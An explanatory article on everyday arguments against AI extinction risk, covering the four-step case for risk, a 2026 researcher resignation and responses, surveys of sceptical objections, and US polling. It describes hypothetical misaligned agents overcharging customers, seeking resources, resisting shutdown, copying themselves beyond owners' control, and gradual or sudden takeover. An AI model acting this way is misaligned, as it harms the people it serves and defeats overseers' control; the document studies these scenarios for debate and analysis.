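# Common-Sense Arguments Against AI Risk: Why They Persuade and How They Fare Against the Evidence

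## The claim about AI risk and the everyday replies to it

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The term excludes other harms of AI, such as chatbot fraud, lost jobs and data centres' water use. Philip Ball, a critic of warnings about AI risk, lists several in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026): the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, Stephen Hawking's regular prophecies, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers.

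Many people who hear the claim reject it within a sentence or two. They say that something so clever would not do something so stupid, that AI is only a tool, or that we can always unplug it. For years, mostly specialists had this debate. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it became a gut-level question for "millions of ordinary people" in September 2026.

### The case in four steps

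The case for AI risk has many versions, and most of them fit a chain of four steps:

1. Companies build very capable AI systems, in the end more capable than people.
2. These systems act as agents: they choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal.
3. Some of the agents are misaligned: they pursue something other than what their developers or users intended.
4. People fail to stop or correct them in time.

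The leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling a social occasion, according to *The Problem*, a statement of the case for AI risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about the danger. Writing in 2025, MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

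An AI agent carries out a whole task for its user, such as selling a used car, where a chatbot would only estimate the car's value. In September 2026, Manx Radio reported, Meta released an assistant in the United States that can sell a car, book travel and send emails on its owner's behalf. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes systems that take on much longer tasks, lasting hours, days or weeks, and go about them the way "a smart employee would", asking for clarification where they need it.

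Agency comes in degrees, though. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022), which sets out the case for AI risk in order to list the holes in it, illustrates these degrees with a thermostat. A simple thermostat only moves a room towards 68 degrees. A more capable one also opens and closes the windows. A far more agentic system would upgrade the house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. The case for AI risk depends on systems being some way along this range, but Grace is unsure how far. She is also unsure whether the market favours the most agentic systems, since a system that pursues its objective by every available route is awkward to own.

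An AI agent is misaligned when it does well at something nobody intended. For example, a company might instruct an agent to maximise revenue, and the agent might start billing customers for things they never ordered. Revenue would go up, so the agent would not have malfunctioned in the usual sense. Grace uses the same instruction to illustrate the larger worry that a system whose only aim is revenue might enrich its owner for some time while gaining influence, then do society serious damage. Those who make the case expect such problems partly because nobody knows how to give a powerful system a chosen goal, and partly because training can leave a system with a different goal from the one its developers trained for.

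The billing agent's owner has to pay some refunds and gets a week of bad press, which is far less serious than extinction. Most versions of the case explain how AI could do that much harm through instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, a woman saving to open a bakery and a neighbour saving to sail round the world both want money and want to stay alive. Two agents can therefore come into conflict even when their goals are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. A world of red cubes would suit them both, but they become rivals if there is too little energy for both projects.

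Whether an agent has reason to seek resources depends on its goal. Someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them has no reason to spend that time raising money to play better chess, so the argument needs agents with long-term goals. Those goals must also differ enough from human ones. People's values vary, and Grace points out that an AI system within that range might be no worse than a stranger in charge. She does not think anyone knows how close to human values is close enough.

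Grace describes two ways people might fail to stop such agents. In the first, AI overtakes people quickly, either through new technology and shrewd planning or through a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the second, AI systems end up with most of the money and influence over the years because they are better than people at getting them.

Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply:

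P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(agents, if built) × P(badly misaligned, if agents) × P(not stopped, if badly misaligned)

Someone who puts each of the four factors at 56% ends up at about 10%, while someone who is certain of three and gives the fourth 2% ends up at 2%. A critic can therefore accept most of the argument and still reject its conclusion if one factor is unlikely enough.

Supporters of the case disagree widely about how strong the chain is. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies on weaker claims. It treats superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, as a matter of time, allows at least a 1% chance of it within five years, and adds that with stakes this high nobody can be confident that humanity would survive for long. Its case for caution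 and research would hold even if any one of the four steps had a fairly low probability.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and denied that this was a marketing stunt. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

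Coxon's complaint was more specific than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and he thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what racing would lead to later.

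Coxon's standing immediately became part of the argument. He had spent about three years in AI research, most of it at OpenAI and about four months at Anthropic. He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

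Hubinger's figure spread more widely than his caveats. It was a personal estimate of the risk from future systems. He wrote, in a remark Manx Radio reported, that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about AI that uses its own abilities to build a smarter successor. He did not explain how AI would cause extinction, as GDN Online observed. His "within the next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's "by the end of the decade" leaves about four years. Coxon was also reporting what people in the industry think *could* happen, and gave no probability.

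Others in the field backed the two men. Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Hinton called Hubinger's number "not unreasonable" on British television.

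Politicians responded within days. The US senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter asking for an international treaty. A Pentagon official, however, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Another article in Fortune (2026) suggested that Coxon's warning might be the first about AI to reach the mainstream.

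Sceptics replied almost as quickly. On 9 September a reader of Slashdot, a news site with a technical readership, posted a comment headed "This is just a distraction" under *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that she was shocked by the posts and that some of it could be "PR and marketing", with both companies heading for the stock market. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted his account of what people at the companies think, but not as evidence that they are right. Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of a billionaire campaign to profit from panic. The argument continued in October, when the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander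 exchanged open letters. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) answers Pinker's list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous.

### What makes a reply a common-sense argument

A common-sense argument is one whose premises come from everyday experience of people, tools and past technologies and need no technical knowledge. Experts can make such arguments too. Marcus and Hall are experts, but their suggestion that a company talks up its product relies only on everyday experience of how people sell things. Grace questions whether a system with inconsistent preferences would become more consistent by modifying itself. That may be a good objection, but it isn't a common-sense one because its premises don't come from everyday experience.

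Seven common-sense arguments recur. Four of them address steps in the chain. "Too far off" is about building very capable systems, "only a tool" is about whether they will be agents, "too clever to be that stupid" is about misalignment, and "the off switch" is about stopping them. The other three address the warning itself. "We have heard this before" is about the record of earlier warnings, the distraction argument is that attention to AI risk takes attention or resources away from harms AI does now, and "the sales pitch" is about the motives of those who give the warning.

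Any such argument raises three questions: whether it persuades, whether it is sound, and whether evidence can settle it. People often confuse these questions. Polls and experiments can measure how well an argument persuades an audience, including a lay audience, meaning people with no training or professional work in AI. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. It can be persuasive without being sound, or the reverse.

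Whether evidence can settle an argument depends on the kind of claim being made, and the September dispute included all the main kinds. Hubinger's remark that present models pose a low risk is a claim about the present, and tests and incident reports can already provide evidence about it. His 10% is a forecast. Marcus's statement that each new alarm brings investors in with billions more is a claim about cause, which investment records could in principle support or count against. Another Slashdot reader objected that AI "does not think, at least not the way we think", and whether that is true depends largely on the definition of thinking. Whether existing harms deserve attention ahead of a catastrophe that may never come is partly a question of values, and measurement can't answer that part.

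Forecasts drew the most criticism in September. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) objected that most non-technical people, including journalists, take a senior safety researcher's "10%" for an expert estimate. He added that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. VandeHei and Allen urged members of Congress to take the warnings seriously, but conceded that such warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

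## The arguments as they are made in print and in interviews

The psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen had published most of the common-sense arguments by 2023. Columnists repeated them in the autumn of 2026, sometimes in a weaker form. An eighth argument, also common in print, is that intelligence is not the same as power, so a machine that outthinks people would not necessarily overpower them.

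### Arguments about the machine

Pinker gave "too smart to be that dumb" its best-known form in 2018, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He was answering stories about AI that takes instructions literally. In one, an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. In another, an AI told to make people happy puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Pinker thinks these stories are self-refuting because the engineers are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine yet give it control of the universe without testing it, and the machine can rewire brains but cannot work out what its makers meant. His main premise is that weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means in context are part of intelligence itself, so nobody could build a superintelligence and forget to include them.

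The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) goes further than Pinker. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, he argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's survival. Pinker argues that a very intelligent system would understand what people want, but he doesn't seem to think it would therefore care. In the same essay, he treats goals as separate from intelligence and writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something."

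The tool argument is much older. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Ada Lovelace on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Andreessen made a version of the argument in June 2023. According to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", since AI is only mathematics and code running on computers that people own and control. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive.

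LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a better case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, because theirs doesn't depend on what counts as alive. They argue that people associate intelligence with a desire for power because humans descend from primates for whom dominance was an advantage. Intelligence alone doesn't produce that desire, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, so dominance seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that AI never went through natural selection and has no survival instinct, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Pinker made a similar argument in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes his remark that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male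 psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

Writers give the fewest reasons for "we can unplug it," perhaps because it seems obvious. Pinker points to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an astronaut disables the rebellious computer HAL with a screwdriver. He adds that someone could always imagine a computer that nobody can tamper with, and that the remedy is not to build one. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell was already complaining in 2016 that people say "switch them off" as if a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to think of that. The argument is harder to dismiss when it doesn't depend on a single switch. Franzen expects humanity to have many ways to fight back, including other AI systems of similar power on its side.

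Pinker also argues that being clever does not in itself make an AI powerful. He writes that a hostile AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligence that instantly designs a faster chip for itself, then discovers that it needs a factory, imported materials and a power supply to make one.

Grace develops this argument furthest, in her list of holes in the case for AI risk. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that millions of people have built up and from institutions that let strangers work together. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a scientist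 of legendary ability, working on it. Grace therefore sees little reason to expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to invent more than a whole society. But she also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so her argument counts mainly against a sudden takeover by a few systems and much less against a gradual one by many.

### Arguments about timing and about the warning

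In its simplest form, the "too far off" argument is a forecast. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) discusses a popular version that likens worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It also quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who thinks that designing specific safeguards for general AI today is like designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Littman's objection is that nobody can do useful work on the problem yet, so even someone who fully expects superintelligence could agree with him.

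Pinker supported the "too far off" argument in 2018 by saying that he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a person. The leading companies now say they are trying to build it, so that premise no longer holds, although AGI could still be far off. In September 2026, Marcus limited his reassurance to a specific period, telling readers that they need not worry about AI killing everyone by 2030.

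People who call AI risk science fiction sometimes mean only that it resembles a film, which is poor evidence for or against the risk. LeCun and Zador open with HAL and with Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The columnist Michael Hiltzik also began *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (October 2026) with the Terminator films, though he acknowledged that the current alarm grew out of real episodes in which AI systems went on hacking sprees.

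Pinker uses better evidence, the record of past warnings. He writes that for half a century people have expected ruin from overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war, and more recently from runaway nanobots and from particle colliders that might create a black hole. Someone who has heard so many alarms has some reason to discount the next one. But Pinker also says nobody can promise that a cataclysm will never happen, and he takes nuclear war and climate change seriously. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, looks instead at the forecasters' record. He says most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and he thinks working in the industry makes them less reliable.

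Ball's title also states the distraction argument. LeCun and Zador had made it earlier, listing AI weapons, lost jobs and growing inequality as more pressing harms. The argument is most plausible when it starts from the fact that newspapers, parliaments and charities have limited time and money, so whatever they spend on an unlikely catastrophe is lost to people AI is already harming. Marcus goes further and says the constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse.

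The sales-pitch argument is the one most shaped by 2026. Ball, writing in Prospect, describes the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the AI industry has imposed. The summary of a commentary by Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, reads, "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Neither writer needs to accuse anyone of lying, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it, and people ordinarily discount what a seller says about the goods.

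### Five kinds of premise

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, define the five kinds of claim on which such arguments rest:

- A present fact is something that is or has been the case, such as "data centres have off switches". Facts about the past belong here too.
- A forecast is a claim that something will happen: "AI will not outdo people this century."
- A causal claim links one thing to another: "cutting the power stops the system."
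- A definition fixes what counts as what: "a thing without feelings cannot have goals."
- A value claim says what is good, bad or more important: "people who are suffering now come first."

People can check a claim about the present by collecting data and a causal claim by running tests. They can update a forecast as events unfold. To settle a dispute over a definition, the two sides need to agree on what their words mean, and to settle one over values, they may need to bargain.

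All eight arguments combine at least two kinds of premise. Grace ends each of her counterarguments with a sketch of the world in which it holds, and these sketches are useful for testing the arguments. If cleverness is not power, for example, AI systems contribute more to technology than the best human geniuses but less than society as a whole, and their human owners keep the proceeds. Events that depart from a sketch count against its argument.

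| Argument | Main premises | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too smart to be that dumb | Intelligence includes grasping what people mean (definition). A system able to do great harm will act on what it grasps (forecast). | A very capable system correctly reports what its user wanted and does something else |
| Only a tool | AI has no aims except those people give it (present fact). Only life or evolution produces other aims (cause). | A system works towards an end that nobody gave it, over many steps |
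| We can unplug it | People will notice the danger in time and still be able to reach the switch (forecast). Switching the system off ends the danger (cause). | A system blocks its own shutdown or copies itself to computers outside its owner's control |
| Cleverness is not power | Power comes mostly from shared knowledge, money and institutions (cause). People will keep control of these (forecast). | AI systems gain money, access or influence that nobody meant to give them |
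| Too far off | AI well beyond human ability is many decades away (forecast). Safety work done now will not help later (cause). | AI takes over steadily longer and less familiar tasks, or safeguards built for early systems work on later ones |
| Science fiction and false alarms | Earlier warnings of doom came to nothing (present fact). This warning is of the same sort (definition) and will go the same way (forecast). | Specific, dated predictions by those who give the warning come true |
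| Distraction | Attention to AI risk takes attention or money from present harms (cause). Present harms matter more (value). | Attention to present harms holds steady or grows while attention to AI risk grows |
| Sales pitch | The people who warn gain by it (present fact). They warn because they gain (cause). | People who lose money by the warning, or have nothing to sell, give the same warning |

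Every argument here rests partly on a forecast or a causal claim, so evidence bears on all of them to some degree. Their definitions are harder to test, because someone who defines intelligence to include good sense can see a capable system behave foolishly and conclude that it was never intelligent.

### What "it is just a tool" leaves unsaid

People rarely state every premise of an argument, and usually they have no need to. In "it is raining, so take an umbrella", everyone can supply the missing claim that people prefer to stay dry. "It is just a tool" leaves out much more. Written out in full, Andreessen's version needs something like this:

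1. AI consists of code and computers, and people control it. (Present fact, stated)
2. AI is not alive. (Present fact, stated)
3. Only living things have goals. (Definition, unstated)
4. A system without goals of its own does only what people tell it to do. (Cause, unstated)
5. Telling it what to do gets it to do what they meant. (Cause, unstated)
6. Future AI will be like present AI in all these respects. (Forecast, unstated)
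7. Nobody will use such a tool to cause a catastrophe. (Forecast, unstated)
8. Therefore AI will not cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

The third premise depends on what we mean by "goal". A chess program is not alive, and it plays towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. People would disagree about whether to call that a goal, but the program plays the same moves either way.

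The fourth and fifth premises are less obvious than comparisons with household tools make them look. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), summarising Andreessen, says that AI is no more likely to decide to kill someone than a toaster is to decide to burn the house down. But toasters can start house fires without deciding to, so ruling out catastrophe requires ruling out large accidents as well as malice. The fifth premise fails for the overcharging billing agent, whose owner told it to raise revenue but did not intend it to overcharge.

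The seventh premise is unusual because many people who call AI a tool reject it. LeCun and Zador think people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and they can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war under human command. Franzen and Hiltzik worry more about the people behind AI than about AI itself. These writers defend the narrower conclusion that AI will not destroy humanity *on its own*, which doesn't depend on the seventh premise but is less comforting.

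LeCun and Zador swap the second and third premises for the claims that AI did not evolve and that only evolution produces a drive for survival or dominance. This improves the argument because it replaces a definition with a causal claim that experiments can test.

### Two surveys by an opponent of the sceptics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the best-known catalogues of these arguments. His 2021 survey builds on earlier lists, including one from Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think, and sorts 35 objections under six headings: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The objections include "too far", "just a tool", "turn it off" and Pinker's argument, which is listed as "If AI is as Capable as You Say, it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes". Yampolskiy rebuts most of them in a few sentences each. He leaves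 about two dozen more for later work, including the objections that AI risk is science fiction and that AI has existed for 65 years without destroying humanity.

He does not survey the objections neutrally. He likens some scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial, classes six objections as "biased", and leaves out others as too weak to describe. The survey is good evidence that people make these arguments and of how many varieties there are, but it is a poor guide to how strong the arguments are and doesn't count how often people make them.

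Yampolskiy's 2021 list does not include the argument that warnings about AI risk are a sales pitch. He does discuss financial motives, but to explain why people in the industry play the risk down, as tobacco companies once did with cigarettes. Five years later, critics were using the same companies' interests to explain why insiders talk the risk up. Both sides rely on the everyday premise that people say what pays them, but that premise alone doesn't establish whether talking the risk up or playing it down is more profitable.

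The 2023 survey, which Yampolskiy wrote with the independent researcher Vemir Michael Ambartsoumean, covers more ground and quotes more sceptics directly. It includes a variant of the "too smart" argument from the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who argued that an AI unstable enough to behave as it does in doomsday stories could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a system can be stable and still pursue the wrong goal. They group the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". This method assumes that every objection contains a mistake, so the survey cannot be used as evidence that every objection does.

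### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong, who work at business schools, wanted to describe the debate without judging it. They took 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The episodes are interviews with scientists, executives and other prominent guests, and typically last two or three hours. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then independently broke each summary into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and a third compared the two results and produced the final version.

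This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances. A typical argument had about five premises, and 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. The models filled gaps on the assumption that each guest meant to argue coherently, so the exact figure depends on how readily they inferred a missing premise. The differences between types of claim are more informative. Guests stated 95% of their forecasts and 91% of their facts, but only about two-thirds of their causal claims and about 60% of their definitions and value claims. The tool argument fits this pattern because it leaves out a definition and causal claims. On the podcast, Andreessen argued that AI risk is unfounded speculation. The models found ten premises in his argument, of which he stated four, including a version of "too smart to be that dumb".

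Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments against 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests that the premises were extracted well, but the check didn't test whether the summaries were faithful to the interviews or whether the models performed the next step well.

In that step, Koçak and colleagues looked at the 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same guest. The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory, then searched those pairs for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests settled everything else.

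The guests mostly agreed about what AI is like now and what would be terrible, but they disagreed about how things work and what will happen next. Causal claims accounted for 40% of the roots of their disagreements and forecasts for 26%. Together these made up about two-thirds of the roots but only 39% of the premises. Present facts also made up 39% of the premises, but 19% of the roots. Values accounted for 11% of the roots.

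For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared on separate episodes, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, starting with systems as smart as a cat, with engineers adding safeguards at each stage as they did with jet engines. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In the models' analysis, their dispute depends on three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology is any guide when there might be no recovering from the first failure.

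The study also gives a rough count of the sceptical arguments. Ten guests argued that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon, and eight that AI is a tool and the danger lies in human misuse. Four relied on human oversight, including the option of unplugging the system, and another four on the idea that real intelligence rules out single-minded, catastrophic goals. Four said that fear of doom holds back progress or crowds out real concerns. None of the 38 optimistic lines of argument is that AI companies promote the danger to sell their products. The closest are a complaint that people can use fear of AI to control regulation, and a theory that prominent men in science feel threatened by anything smarter than they are. The recordings end six months before Coxon's resignation, and many of the guests run or work for technology companies, so the argument's absence may be weak evidence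 of how common it is elsewhere.

These counts do not represent public opinion. One host chose the guests, and Koçak and colleagues describe them as experts or close to it. Each guest had hours to explain a view to an interviewer who pressed for reasons, while most people who say "just unplug it" never have to explain why. Experts also have no reason to argue about a value they all share, even though their listeners might not share it. The interviews do not show whether anyone in the audience found an argument convincing, or whether the guests reached their own opinions by the reasoning they gave.

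## What members of the public say when they disagree

Polls in the United States find that most people are worried about AI risk, which suggests that the common-sense arguments have not persuaded the public there. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all, with only 11% choosing the latter.

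The poll appeared three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when warnings about AI were all over the news, so it may have measured concern near a peak. A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people, but the sceptics are still a minority, and the common-sense arguments have not reassured most of the country.

### Concern, belief and priority

How much people worry about something doesn't always match how likely they think it is. Many parents worry about kidnapping even though they know it is rare, and some smokers expect smoking to shorten their lives but hardly worry about it. Pollsters measure concern, belief and priority with different questions, and the answers differ considerably.

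Quinnipiac asked how concerned people are that AI could *potentially* threaten human survival, so even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully answer "somewhat concerned."

A poll for Politico came closer to measuring belief. On 13–15 September, the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), the Russian state news agency's article on the same poll, gives the remaining answers: 15% saw a small risk, 7% saw none, and the rest could not say. Few people, then, believe there is no risk, which is the view that a flat "we can just unplug it" would support.

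Belief was lower in an earlier survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument in late May and early June. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The September news may explain why Politico's figures are higher, but the wording may too, since a "moderate" risk can be well short of likely.

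None of these percentages should be taken too literally. In an older YouGov survey, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. Some people seem to call anything they can imagine "somewhat likely".

Far fewer people treat AI as a priority than worry about it or believe in the risk. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey listed AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought AI would probably end humanity but left it off that list. That 25% made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affect their own lives. They may also think that voting can't do much about it, or they may not believe the answer they gave the pollster about extinction.

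Questions about government policy get stronger answers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can call something important without giving anything up for it, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Questions that include a trade-off are a better test. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause, against 31% who wanted development to continue for its benefits.

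### Dangerous people or dangerous machines

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. So at least 40% of the sample must have been concerned about human survival but not chosen AI agents as the greater concern.

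This fits the version of the tool argument in which the danger comes from whoever holds the tool. Many Americans may well agree that AI is a tool and still not be reassured. But Quinnipiac's question forced a choice, so not everyone in the 52% dismisses the risk from autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That question covers any harm to people, a much wider category than extinction.

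University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concludes that Americans largely see generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) as having limited agency, which would support the tool argument more directly. Some of the evidence is that only 28.9% think such systems can operate in the public's best interest and only 24.5% think they are transparent, but these questions are closer to measuring trust. Someone who expected AI to pursue bad aims of its own would give the same answers as someone who thought of it as a tool.

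Using AI does not seem to make people calmer about it. In an older YouGov survey, 37% of those who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. Frequent users may differ from other people in age or in how much they read about AI, so using the tools may not be what worries them. Still, if everyday experience with a helpful chatbot were enough to make the danger seem absurd, we would expect frequent users to be less concerned than people who never use AI.

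### A political split

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November with a smaller sample, the figures were 18% and 25%.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives.

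Other polls also find a partisan gap, though its size varies. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's question covered all the risks of AI, and these figures include only people who chose the strongest answer. Perhaps the two parties differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry.

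The partisan split looks fairly new. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Clearer Thinking, which studied 16 worries about AI, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. By March 2026 a gap had appeared on a related question that didn't mention AI, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans telling YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race.

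None of the common-sense arguments, such as the claim that we could switch a dangerous AI off, is obviously left-wing or right-wing. If people's judgements of the arguments were all that mattered, it would be odd for liberals to have moved 19 points in three years while conservatives did not move. Some people are probably following politicians and commentators they trust, and Trump has played down the danger. But conservatives did not become less concerned, so three years of reassuring arguments don't seem to have persuaded many of them.

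### The reasons people give

Polls like these measure how many people disagree, but not why. The best evidence on their reasons is a 2023 study by Rethink Priorities, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

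For the follow-up, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They said whether they agreed with the statement and briefly explained why in their own words. The researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one comment could fall under several.

| Theme | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Example |
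|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| Not yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
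| Science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

The percentages cover only the participants who disagreed. Among all 1,101 participants, about 11% said other priorities mattered more, fewer than 3% said AI would be under control, and about 1% mentioned science fiction. Even these figures are rough, because Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the population.

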